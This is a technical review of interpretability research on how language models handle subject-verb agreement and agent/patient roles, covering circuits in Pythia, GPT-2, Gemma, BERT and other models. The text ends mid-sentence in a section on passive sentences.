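Up to step 512 of 143,000, the models preferred singular verbs whatever the subject, so they got fewer than 2% of pairs right. By step 2,000, the billion-parameter model scored 99.0% and the smaller ones had a median of 96.9% (range 88.5% to 100%). By the end of training, these scores had fallen slightly, to 94.8% and 91.7%. The billion-parameter model's remaining errors came in sentences whose distractor had the opposite number from the subject, so attraction probably explains them.

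The models' accuracy on agreement levelled off within the first 2% of training, but the components that produced agreement kept changing. The table shows how much the billion-parameter model relied on three heads at the last word before the verb. Each figure is the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency, in percent, and a dash means the head was not among the top five. Layers and heads are numbered from zero.

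| Training step | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5 | 48.4 | – |
| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | – |
| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

The leading head also changed in six of the ten smaller models. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three of them, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. None of the models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training. A study that examined only one checkpoint could therefore correctly identify the head that carries the subject's number at that point and still be wrong about the same model later in training.

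The first job also came to depend on fewer components during training. Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons (the individual units inside an MLP) at the subject's position by multiplying each neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly the agreement gap responds to it. They then intervened on the top-ranked neurons to confirm the effect. In the billion-parameter model, it took about 555 neurons to reach 50% on both scores at step 2,000, but 21 at step 18,000 and 31 at the end. Eight of the smaller models went from needing 345 to 766 neurons to needing 6 to 58.

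The other two smaller models had sudden jumps in their training loss, and the number of neurons they needed rose again at the same points. In one model, the number rose from 35 to 255, and the model lost much of its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects before relearning it.

The neurons and heads changed together during training. Early on, most of the relevant neurons affected the verb through head 7 in layer 15. Later, many of them worked through head 7 in layer 13. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, scattered circuit serves as scaffolding for a more specialised one, but leave that idea for others to test.

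*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) had already traced agreement in Pythia models and attributed it mainly to MLPs, with little activity in attention heads. The two accounts are compatible if many MLPs process the subject's number but only one or two heads move it from one position to another. When a distractor separates the subject from the verb, at least one head must do this because an MLP can't.

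### Eighteen neurons and one head

Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit in the finished billion-parameter model to ten neurons at the subject, head 7 in layer 13, and eight neurons at the last word before the verb.

The ten neurons at the subject detect plurals. One in layer 5 had an average activation of 3.31 on plural nouns and about −0.10 on both singular nouns and non-nouns. The circuit therefore seems to mark a singular subject by leaving these neurons almost inactive. The first MLP may create the number information that these neurons amplify. Ablating it at the subject raised the loss on the correct verb by 0.82 nats, while ablating the MLP in layer 5 made almost no difference. Yao and colleagues left the first MLP out of the circuit because removing it disrupts much more than agreement.

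The head then carries the number to the end of the phrase. On its own it scores 67% for necessity and 68% for sufficiency. It passes on 256 numbers at each position, but agreement depends on only one direction among them. The researchers trained a search method to find a direction v such that patching only the part of the head's vector along v changes the verb. To test its necessity, they replaced the head's vector x with

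x′ = x + (m·v − x·v) v

where m is the average vector. This sets the part of x along v to its average and leaves the other 255 dimensions alone. The single direction scored 70.9% for necessity and 71.5% for sufficiency, slightly more than the whole head. The other 255 dimensions scored −4.5% and −3.3%, which means that averaging or patching them slightly strengthened the preference for the right verb.

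By the end of training, the head was copying the subject's number from two words, the subject itself and the preposition "near". Patching only what it copied from the subject had an effect of 0.38, compared with 0.18 for the preposition. The two articles contributed almost nothing. Since the sentences in a pair differ only in the subject, any difference at "near" must have come from "guard" or "guards" through an earlier attention head. A head can therefore retrieve the subject's number without attending to the subject, but a test that compares attention with dependencies would count its attention to "near" as a miss.

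The last eight neurons affect the choice of verb directly; three favour the right form and five favour the wrong one. One of the three, in layer 14, has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, and it promotes "are", "were" and "have". Ablating all five neurons that favour the wrong form increased the agreement gap by 24.7%.

This circuit has about one six-thousandth as many neurons as all the MLPs at the same positions and layers. Together with the head, those MLPs scored 83% for necessity and 88% for sufficiency, only slightly higher than the small circuit's 78% and 83%. The researchers also replaced the activations of all the neurons outside the circuit, at the same positions and layers, with those from sentences of the opposite number. This changed the agreement gap only from 3.48 to 3.54.

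Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit is only part of the model's mechanism. They chose some neurons by hand, and head 2 in layer 15 and neurons at the preposition also carry some of the number information.

### Relative clauses and natural text

A circuit found with one sentence pattern might work only for that pattern, so the researchers tried the same 18 neurons and head on others:

| Text before the verb | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
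|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| No distractor | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Wikipedia sentences | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The object relative clause is demanding because "doctor" is also the subject of a verb, "liked". The circuit still carries the number of "guard". However, the distractors in both kinds of relative clause were always singular, so they differed in number from the subject only when the subject was plural.

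The natural text was 80 Wikipedia sentences, and Yao and colleagues wrote versions of them with the opposite grammatical number. The circuit also worked with 13 new subject nouns (82% sufficiency) and 36 new verbs (85%). Sufficiency was still 85% when sentences started with a phrase such as "At the office", so the circuit doesn't depend on the subject being the second word.

Adding one adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced the circuit's sufficiency to 42%, though the model still strongly preferred the right verb, with a gap of 3.70. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons nearest the output work only when the verb comes right after a noun phrase. Other neurons presumably take over after an adverb, perhaps using number information from the same head.

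None of the constructed patterns is passive. A few of the Wikipedia openings, such as "The tactics employed by the Anzac Mounted Division", contain passive clauses, but the researchers didn't score these separately. The circuit should still apply to many passives because the test verbs include "was" and "were". A left-to-right model has to predict "were" in "The guards near the doctor were" without access to the next word, which could be "saving" or "saved". The prediction therefore can't depend on whether the guards turn out to be agents or patients.

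### Why number swaps in GPT-2 pointed to no single head

Five years earlier, Finlayson and colleagues had swapped the subject's number in GPT-2 and found no head with a clear, consistent role. They used six sentence structures, with 300 prompts for each, and measured the ratio

y = p(wrong verb) / p(right verb)

The total effect of changing the subject in the text is

total effect = y after the swap / y before − 1

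"Right" and "wrong" keep their original meanings after the swap. If the correct verb is 32 times as likely as the other for both singular and plural subjects, y rises from 1/32 to 32 and the total effect is 32 × 32 − 1 = 1,023. When the verb came immediately after the subject, GPT-2's total effects ranged from about 1,000 to 5,000. To measure one component's indirect effect, the researchers kept the original text and gave that component the value it would have had after the swap.

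For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, these indirect effects were about evenly split between positive and negative. In most structures they added up to almost zero, and Finlayson and colleagues thought the effects might be noise. The most consistently positive head usually had only a small effect.

The type of intervention probably explains much of the contrast with Pythia. Finlayson and colleagues followed the method of *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020), which replaces only a head's attention weights, whereas Yao and colleagues replace its whole output. Suppose a head copies −1 from "key" and +1 from "keys", with a weight of 0.60 on the singular noun and 0.55 on the plural. Its output in the singular sentence is −0.60. Replacing only the weight changes this to −0.55, which still signals a singular subject, while replacing the whole output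 gives +0.55, which signals a plural one. The first method could therefore miss a head that always attends to the subject and copies its number.

Finlayson and colleagues found more consistent effects when they set heads to zero, as we would expect from this example, because zeroing a head removes the copied number along with everything else. One head in the first layer mattered in every structure. It always attended to the second word of the prompt, which was the subject in most of the structures, so it could find the subject by position. Several heads in the last layers also contributed, but none stood out.

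The result also depends on the model, but GPT-2 small does seem to have heads that influence the verb's form. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, replaced the outputs of its heads and found the largest effect in head 7 of layer 11, the last layer. This only weakly supports the explanation based on the intervention. The plural subjects were pairs such as "Alice and Bob", which differ from "Alice" in more than number. For these subjects, a circuit of 23 heads had an accuracy of only 0.53, compared with 0.88 for the full model. Africa also warns that the heads might simply attend to the first token.

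Yao and colleagues also measured heads only at the last word before the verb, where the model needs the subject's number to predict the verb. Position may explain another finding by Finlayson and colleagues, that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects of individual neurons kept rising towards the last layer. When any word separated them, even an adverb, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero.

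That is the shape to expect if the researchers changed neurons at the subject's position. When "keys" comes right before the verb, the model predicts the verb from the vector at "keys", so even neurons in the last layer can affect it. When other words intervene, a neuron at "keys" can affect the verb only through an attention head in a later layer, so neurons in the last layer can't affect it. The two curves could therefore come from the same neurons in different positions.

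The Pythia results suggest that the model uses partly the same mechanism for inputs with and without a prepositional phrase. Patching the activations of the same 18 neurons and head from inputs without a prepositional phrase, such as "The guards", into inputs with one had a sufficiency of 59%, compared with 84% when both inputs had one.

### The same head in English and Spanish

Gemma, a family of open models from Google, also has a head that carries grammatical number along a single direction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, patched the outputs of heads in Gemma 2B on sentences where a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. Head 7 in layer 13 had the largest effect. The match with Pythia is a coincidence, since head numbers have no shared meaning across models.

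This head attends broadly to the text before the verb. Another head, in layer 17, focuses on the subject noun but has a smaller effect on the verb. Choosing the head that attends most clearly to the subject would therefore have missed the most important one. Patching showed that the word "that" and the verb after it also receive information about the subject in the middle layers, so the broad head may collect the subject's number from several places.

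A neuron in the MLP of the same layer responds to the head's output. A positive activation promotes plural verb forms such as "are" and "were", and a negative one promotes the singular forms "is", "has" and "was". The same head and neuron do this in Spanish.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà then tested whether the two languages share the number direction. They found the direction in the head's outputs on English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones:

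new output = old output ± α × English number direction

The constant α sets the strength of the change. Adding the direction made the model prefer plural Spanish verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the reverse. In one example, "es" and "era" ("is" and "was") dropped out of the ten most likely next words and "son" and "eran" ("are" and "were") replaced them. Predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same, so the direction changes little besides number.

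Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each have a similar head, but in Gemma 2 2B the English direction completely reversed the preference only for plural Spanish subjects. English and Spanish are fairly similar languages with a lot of text online, so success with this pair doesn't show that all languages share the mechanism.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, from August 2026, covers 29 languages and six open models. In the forms tested, the verb changed with the subject in 24 of the languages but not in Chinese, Danish, Norwegian or Swedish, and English was an intermediate case. The prompts resembled entries in a grammar book, with "Conjugation of the verb", an infinitive, "in present tense:" and then a pronoun. The researchers patched each head's output between prompts with different pronouns and measured how far this restored the preference for the right ending. They then compared the maps of important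 heads between languages within the same model.

Among the languages whose verbs change, the average correlation between maps was 0.59. English changes the present-tense verb only after subjects like "she", and it was more similar to these languages in those cases. This held in all six models, which suggests that the overlap depends on the grammatical task and not just on the language.

But a correlation of 0.59 is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the Spanish experiment. The comparison did not distinguish positive effects from negative ones, so a head that helped in one language and hurt in another would count as a match. It also did not test whether one language's number information works in another. The prompts had no distractor, and the study included only cases that the model got right, so it provides little evidence about how the models carry number past another noun or why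 they sometimes fail.

### Whether the carrying head is an induction head

On these sentences, the Pythia head that carries the subject's number is not doing strict induction. In "The guard near the doctors", "doctors" has no earlier occurrence to match, and the circuit promotes "is", which hasn't appeared yet. Agreement also differs from induction in needing only the subject's number, which a single direction can represent, rather than the identity of a particular token.

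The head doesn't clearly fit Ren and colleagues' looser definition either, because their relation index counts only pairs of words that have both already appeared, and here the model hasn't produced the verb yet.

Timing can't settle the question. Most Pythia models form induction heads at around step 1,000, as Tigges and colleagues also found, and subject-verb agreement appears by about step 2,000. But head 7 in layer 13 became the main carrier of the subject's number only by step 18,000.

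The same head could also perform induction on other text, because agreement uses only one of its 256 dimensions, leaving plenty of room for other information. Yao and colleagues do not report testing it for induction.

The standard test on repeated random tokens would answer this. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* has a usable version that requires a head to be in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying. The billion-parameter Pythia model has 128 heads, so about six would pass each threshold however low their scores. The raw scores therefore matter too, because a head that attends to the right token only slightly more than average shouldn't count. Running the test on each saved copy of the model would also show whether the head started out doing induction and later changed its role, as many function-vector heads seem to have done.

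If the head passed, researchers could next test whether it uses the same information for copying and agreement. They could average its number direction and measure copying, then restore that direction, average the other 255, and measure copying again. If only the second change damaged copying, the head would be using different information for each task. Both changes have already been tested on agreement. Averaging the number direction removed most of the preference for the right verb, and averaging the rest did no harm. Their effect on copying has not been measured.

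## How models represent who acted and who was acted on

Agreement circuits track the subject, which in a passive sentence is usually the patient (the one acted on). A model also has to use the verb's voice to identify who acted, and a test on active sentences alone can't show whether it does.

In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers in 24 languages to tell subjects from objects using a multilingual BERT's vectors at the nouns. For most languages, accuracy passed 90% in layers 7 to 10. The training nouns came from active clauses, so the classifiers could have learned to detect subjects, agents or a mixture, and the researchers therefore analysed passive subjects separately. The classifiers' decisions correlated strongly with passive voice and with animacy (whether a noun names a living thing), and the researchers concluded that the model doesn't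 encode subjects in purely grammatical terms.

A probe can also infer a noun's grammatical role from the noun alone. *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order* (2022) applied a subject–object probe to the word vectors of BERT and GPT-2 before the first layer, where they contain no information about the rest of the sentence. If the probe classified a noun as a likely subject at this stage, the researchers called it a prototypical subject. They then tested later layers separately on nouns in their expected role and nouns in the other role, because a probe could do well on the first group without using the rest of the sentence.

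Reversible sentences remove most of this help but not word order, so a good test also needs several sentence structures.

### Sentence vectors group by structure

Denning and colleagues looked for roles in the models' internal vectors. They avoided asking the models questions, because a question also tests whether a model understands words like "agent". Other researchers study the models' output. In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models’ Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) tested whether models can tell if a verb suits the roles of the nouns before it.

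The first experiment used 94 active, reversible sentences and compared each with four variants:

| Compared with "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer | same | same |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | same | different |
| The author saved the lawyer | reversed | same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | reversed | different |

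Denning and colleagues tested BERT, GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B. They took one vector per sentence, from the special token at the start in BERT and from the full stop in the other models, and measured how similar in direction each pair of vectors was.

In all four models, the vector for "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to the vector for "The author saved the lawyer" than to the one for "The author was saved by the lawyer". Sentence structure therefore affected the vectors more than roles did. In an online study by Denning and colleagues, 117 people (after three exclusions) instead rated the passive paraphrase as more similar to the original than the active sentence with the roles reversed.

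The vectors may still contain information about roles. The similarity score combines hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a few of these could encode roles without changing the score much. Shared words also had a large effect. All four models placed the reversed sentence closer to the original than "The attorney rescued the writer", which has the same roles and structure as the original but different words. The human ratings are only a rough comparison, since participants judged similarity while the researchers computed it from the models' vectors.

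### Reading roles across twelve structures

The second experiment searched for roles in any subset of the dimensions. With only simple actives and passives, a classifier could use a trick. If two sentences have their nouns in opposite orders and exactly one contains "by", they describe the same event. Denning and colleagues blocked this by using "give" in 12 structures, including these:

- The man gave the woman the milk.
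- It was the milk that the man gave the woman.
- The woman was given the milk by the man.
- The milk was given to the woman by the man.

Each structure also had a version in which the woman gives the milk to the man. With 50 sets of nouns and verbs, this made 1,200 sentences. Denning and colleagues call the person who gets the milk the patient, though many linguists would call that person the recipient and the milk the patient. The experiment therefore tests who gave to whom, which is similar but not identical to the question about saving.

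Researchers subtracted one sentence's vector from another's and trained a linear classifier on the difference to decide whether the two sentences had the same roles or reversed ones. They trained the classifier on ten sentence structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible pairs of test structures.

Accuracy was often significantly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but mostly below 0.6. GPT-2's fifth layer had the highest accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.667. Its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which two structures were left out, and in nearly 35% of cases it was at chance or below. If the classifier had learned a general code for roles, its accuracy shouldn't vary this much.

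Comparing two sentences is also harder than reading one. Suppose a model stores +1 when the man is the giver and −1 when the woman is. Subtracting one sentence's value from the other's gives 0 if the roles are the same, and +2 or −2 if they are reversed, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier can separate 0 from +2 or from −2, but not from both at once, so the method needs a consistent order. The score of 0.995 shows that the method can work for some structures, but low scores are weaker evidence of missing information than they would be for a probe on single sentences.

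### A BERT head that follows the agent

Attention weights gave a clearer result. For each of BERT's 144 heads, Denning and colleagues recorded ten weights between the verb and the three nouns, and trained a classifier on the weights from both sentences in a pair. The classifier for the best head, head 5 in layer 11, reached an accuracy of 0.79 on structures it hadn't seen.

Accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.801 for sentence pairs that matched on voice, object order and the use of an "it was" construction to 0.784 for pairs that differed on all three. The head gave more weight to the agent than to the patient, both at the verb and at the word for the object given. Patients also attended to agents more than agents attended to patients. These patterns held in most of the 12 sentence structures, so the head wasn't simply following the subject.

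The head's success also changes how to read the weak results from the sentence vectors. A head computes its weights from the vectors at the two words involved, so if the weights in layer 11 distinguish roles, those vectors must already contain information that distinguishes them. Denning and colleagues had looked mainly at a single summary token. A separate check on BERT's verb vectors also gave weak results, but a head compares the verb's vector with each noun's, and the information may be easier to find when the two are considered together.

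They tested heads only in BERT because their method needs attention from earlier words to later ones, which the three left-to-right models don't allow. The result shows where one head attends, but not what it copies. They left testing whether the head affects the model's predictions to future work.

### Tying a noun to its role

To tell a sentence from its role-reversed version, a model has to record which noun has which role, which researchers call role-filler binding. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test one mathematical account of how it might do this, the tensor product representation:

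h = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Here f is the vector for a filler, such as "lawyer", and r is the vector for a role. The product f ⊗ r multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, so each combination gets its own number. With the simplest possible vectors, the result looks like this:

| Event | Lawyer as agent | Lawyer as patient | Author as agent | Author as patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
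| The lawyer saves the author | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The author saves the lawyer | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Zhang and McCoy fitted this scheme to the full-stop vectors of three left-to-right models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, using sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". The scheme explained over 60% of the variance in each model. Linear probes could also identify the subject, verb and object from these vectors with high accuracy, and probes built directly from the fitted scheme were about as accurate.

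All these sentences were active, so the subject was always the one who sees. Passives appear only in a patching experiment, where the model had to complete "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the". Patching information about the linguist changed the answer, which shows that the model uses that information. But the model could succeed just by picking the noun that the second sentence hasn't used.

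Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, published in November, designed a better test of roles. They varied a noun's role and its position independently, and then asked the model who had acted. In one example, the question was "Who treated someone?":

| Sentence | Probability of "doctor" | Probability of "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | 0.994 | 0.0002 |
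| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | 0.995 | 0.0002 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | 0.267 | 0.726 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | 0.085 | 0.909 |

The model ranks the right noun higher every time, including in both passives, but it is much less confident when the lawyer is the agent. The hardest case is the passive with the lawyer as agent. Dawlah and colleagues suggest that models are more confident when naming an agent than when ruling out a patient. A simpler explanation is that doctors usually treat people and lawyers don't, so this example isn't fully reversible.

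The main experiment used 2,400 sentences about three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger. The sentences included actives, passives, "it was" constructions, relative clauses and sentences with verbs like "give". The models were Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, which was trained to follow instructions. Within a pair, a linear probe on the vector at the end of the sentence identified the target noun's role with 97.5% to 98.9% accuracy.

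The probe didn't transfer to new people. When Dawlah and colleagues trained it on two pairs and tested it on the third, its accuracy at the end of the sentence was 0.283. Reversing every answer would give 0.717, well above 0.5, so the probe was detecting something systematic. They attribute the reversal to the test's set-up, since it appeared in every kind of vector they tried.

Failure to transfer is weak evidence against binding. Under the tensor product scheme, a probe trained on doctors and nurses could learn to read the number for "doctor as agent", which would not help it classify drivers and passengers. The probe also gets only one final vector for the sentence, with no information about which of the two new nouns to classify. Even a model that represented the roles perfectly could therefore fail this test. A fairer test would require the probe to identify the agent, and would include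 nouns that had appeared in training only as patients.

At the noun itself, where it is clear which noun the probe should classify, accuracy on new pairs was 0.594 for Qwen, 0.644 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.601 for Gemma-3-27B-IT. All three models process text from left to right, so the vector of a noun that opens an active or passive sentence can't contain its role. If half the nouns come first, the best possible accuracy on these sentences is about 0.75, so the scores are closer to the maximum than they appear. The models therefore seem to have some general code for roles that isn't tied to particular people, though three pairs are too few to show how general it is.

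### How concentrated the information is

Some researchers have asked which components handle roles. Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, used pairs of prompts that differ only in the words introducing a role:

- "The driver sent the wall to the" should lead to a destination, such as "office".
- "The driver sent the wall about the" should lead to a topic, such as "plan".

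The study covers eight roles: beneficiary, instrument, goal, source, path, location, time and topic. It leaves out agent and patient, and its template is always in the active voice, so it can't show how a model works out who acted in a passive sentence. The model may not even need to connect the final noun to the verb, since "about the" makes "plan" more likely than "office" after many verbs.

To find the components, Aljaafari and colleagues used a fast approximation to activation patching. They scored each connection from a component u to a later component v as

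score(u → v) = (output of u on prompt 2 − output of u on prompt 1) · g

where g is the gradient of the loss at v's input, averaged over five blends of the two prompts. The score, called an attribution, estimates how much the loss would change if v received u's output from the other prompt. They kept the 200 connections with the largest scores and gave each attention head or MLP the total for its connections.

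According to the abstract, 28 or fewer components account for 89 to 92% of the attribution. For the four roles in the main results, the top 20 components in the billion-parameter Pythia model account for about that much. Reaching 95% took 23 to 25 components in that model and at most 28 in the others.

These percentages make the circuits sound more concentrated than they are. They measure shares of the attribution within the selected circuit, not the whole model, and the finished circuits had only 31 to 36 components. If attribution were spread evenly across 33 components, the top 20 would already hold 61%.

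Few of the components are attention heads. In the diagrams of the finished circuits, which show 18 to 22 components, between two and seven are heads:

| Role | Components | Attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Path | 18 | 2 |
| Goal | 18 | 3 |
| Topic | 19 | 4 |
| Instrument | 20 | 4 |
| Location | 20 | 4 |
| Source | 19 | 5 |
| Beneficiary | 22 | 6 |
| Time | 22 | 7 |

That leaves 14 to 16 other components in each circuit. The model has 16 MLPs, so even if two of those components are the input and output, each circuit includes most of the MLPs. Each circuit includes a smaller share of the model's heads, and some heads recur across circuits. Head 2 in layer 12 appears in at least seven of the eight.

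The overlap between models has a similar explanation. Aljaafari and colleagues took the 30 most important components in each model and, for each pair of models they compared, divided the number of shared components by the number that appear in either set. This gave 0.24 for Pythia models with 14 and 410 million parameters, 0.42 for those with 410 million and one billion, and 0.51 for the one-billion-parameter Pythia model and a Llama model of similar size. For two sets of 30, a score of 0.51 means about 20 shared components. Both models in that last pair have 16 layers, so if both sets include nearly all the MLPs, those alone would account for most of the overlap. The connections between components overlapped much less across models, with scores of 0.11 to 0.17.

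Aljaafari and colleagues also report that the circuits develop gradually, unlike induction heads. They fitted two straight lines to each circuit's concentration during training and looked for the point where the slope changed. The uncertainty intervals were very wide, such as 128 to 114,000 steps for the time role, and they took this as evidence that there was no sudden change. But a wide interval can also mean that the method can't locate a change. For instruments, the best estimate of 50,000 steps lies outside its own interval of 128 to 10,000.

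The set of components in a circuit could also stabilize before the model relied on the circuit consistently. The share of the model's accuracy that a circuit preserved on its own rose and fell sharply during training, especially for the beneficiary role.

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (May 2026), Griffiths and Musolesi did include agents. They trained four small left-to-right models on Wikipedia, with 0.4 to 56.7 million parameters excluding word vectors. They then trained each model to mark the answer to a question in a sentence, such as "Who took a walk?" in "The dog took a long walk in the park". They scored each marked answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one.

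With the transformer layers frozen, the smallest model scored 36.4 and the largest 44.7. Models with random layers scored 24.2 and 26.1, so training on next-word prediction had made the layers more useful for finding roles. Griffiths and Musolesi kept the word vectors trainable, which could have accounted for some of the gain. In a stricter test that trained only the separator token's vector and the answer layer, the advantage remained significant in the two largest models. Not all the sentences are reversible, though, since only the dog in the example could have taken a walk.

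They then searched the MLPs for neurons that responded selectively to agents, set their weights to zero, and trained the whole model on the questions. The table shows the scores on questions about agents:

| Transformer parameters | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| 3.2 million | 13.4 | 11.5 |
| 18.9 million | 12.5 | 14.4 |
| 56.7 million | 9.6 | 24.0 |

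Removing the neurons hurt the two smaller models and helped the two larger ones. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that larger models spread information about agents more widely, and that their agent neurons interfere with the rest. The scores in the table are low, and each comes from one training run, so the large gain in the biggest model should be treated cautiously. Removal also became less harmful as models grew in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, over five runs each. But the models were trained further after the removal, and other neurons could have learned to do what the removed ones did, so a small effect doesn't show that the original model spread the information widely.

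These results are consistent with the compact circuits in Aljaafari and colleagues' study, where a whole MLP counts as one component even though it contains thousands of neurons. Information spread across many neurons could still pass through a few MLPs.

### Whether models use the information

A probe can find a role in a vector even if the model never uses that information. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two checks. The first is a control task, in which researchers give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe does well, it has enough capacity to memorise words, so a high score on the real task is weaker evidence that the vectors encode roles. The second, from Elazar and colleagues, is to remove the direction the probe relies on and measure whether the model performs worse.

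*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows how large the gap can be between what a probe detects in a model and what affects the model's answers, using a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The researchers split the vectors of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model into many separate features, then ranked the features once by their importance to the probe and once by their effect on the answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The results may differ for a probe that detects who acted and who was acted on.

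Dawlah and colleagues ran such interventions on roles, focusing on a small part of the residual stream whose directions tend to make the model produce particular words. They found little information about roles there using a probe, which scored 0.573 to 0.587 at the end of the sentence, below the scores for random subspaces of the same size. They then removed the ten most active directions at one layer and asked the model who had acted.

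In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing these directions at the noun lowered accuracy on questions about roles from 0.990 to 0.740. Removing ten random directions did almost no specific damage, and accuracy on a control question about the participants' professions stayed at 0.920. So a part of the residual stream can matter for answering questions about roles even if probes find little information about roles there.

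This is the strongest causal evidence on agents and patients among these studies, but it doesn't show that the removed directions store the role. The vectors of opening nouns can't contain the role, so some of the damage may come from losing other information the model needs later, such as which noun to name. Removing the same directions at the end of the sentence had no effect, and Qwen3.6-27B showed no damage specific to roles at either position. In Gemma-3-12B, removal at the noun hurt answers to both the role questions and the control question.

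Adding information was less successful. Dawlah and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma-3-12B more or less likely to name a given noun as the agent. But pushing along it had no more effect than control pushes on the difference between sentences where the noun was the agent and sentences where it was the patient. The push changed the model's answer without clearly changing how it represented the noun's role. A separate check of the editing method also failed, so the push may have been too weak.

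None of these interventions identifies an attention head that carries information about who acted and who was acted on. The obvious candidate is BERT's head 5 in layer 11, which researchers could test on pairs of passives with the two nouns swapped. They could mask "lawyer" in "The rescuer was the lawyer", patch in the head's output from the swapped sentence, and check whether BERT gives "author" a higher probability than "lawyer". In a left-to-right model, the test would have to start at "by" or later.

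## How information moves through a passive sentence

After "The victim was examined by the", a left-to-right model should assign high probability to words for someone who examines people, such as "doctor" or "officer". It computes this prediction from the vector at the final "the". That vector starts out the same whatever the verb was, so any information about the earlier words has to reach it through attention.

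### What each word adds

| Word | What the model can now know | What is still open |
|---|---|---|
| The | A noun phrase has started | Who or what it names |
| victim | The likely subject is one person | Whether the victim acts or is acted on |
| was | The sentence may be passive | Whether "examined", "examining" or "asleep" comes next |
| examined | The action, and that the victim is the patient | Whether the sentence will name the agent |
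| by | An agent is likely to follow | Whether a time or place follows instead |
| the | A noun is coming | Which noun |

The model can recognise the passive only at "examined" or later, where an attention head can retrieve information from "was". Any record that the victim is the patient must therefore also be stored at those positions.

At the final "the", the model needs information about what kind of thing examines people and about the role of "by", which introduces the agent here. Information that the victim already has a role also helps, because it makes "victim" a poor guess for the next word.

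Information about the verb could reach "the" in two ways. A head at "the" could attend directly to "examined". Alternatively, one head could copy the information from "examined" to "by", and a head in a later layer could copy it from "by" to "the". This relay would resemble the agreement circuit in Pythia, where the main head got some of its information about the subject's number from the preposition "near".

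### Prompts that differ only in the verb

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked for the components that carry this information. They paired prompts such as "The victim was examined by the", which should end with a person, and "The victim was blinded by the", which should end with something like "flash". Only the verb changes within a pair. GPT-5.4 proposed the nouns and verbs, the researchers inspected them, and another language model screened out implausible combinations. This left 9,532 pairs in which every noun and verb was a single token for all four models tested: GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

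Many nouns could follow each prompt, so the researchers scored whole groups of them:

score = average logit of person nouns − average logit of other nouns

Each group had between 401 and 450 nouns, depending on the model. A model solved a pair if its score was positive after "examined" and negative after "blinded". Random guessing would meet both conditions 25% of the time, and the models did so 45 to 50% of the time.

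A model can fail a pair without misreading the verb. A model that scores +1.2 after one verb and −0.4 after the other passes. One that scores +1.9 and +0.3 fails because it leans towards people in general, even though the verb makes the same difference of 1.6. Some pairs are also debatable. GPT-2's scores differed by 3.74 between "The house was planned by the" and "The house was battered by the", but by only 0.09 between a program that "was reviewed" and one that "was encrypted". People encrypt programs too, so a small difference seems reasonable.

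Models do better when they only have to choose between two sentences. In *When Language Models Fall in Love*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2023) used pairs of sentences, only one of which put a living thing where the verb requires one. Models chose correctly 80% of the time on passives, compared with 86% for people, but matched people on active transitive sentences. Hanna et al. caution that the two tests were set up differently, which may explain the contrast better than any special difficulty with passives.

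### Large circuits and twenty critical connections

To find the circuits, Punzo and colleagues ranked the connections between components with the same gradient-based shortcut that Aljaafari and colleagues used for other roles. They then ran the "blinded" prompt while giving the top-ranked connections their values from the "examined" prompt, and measured

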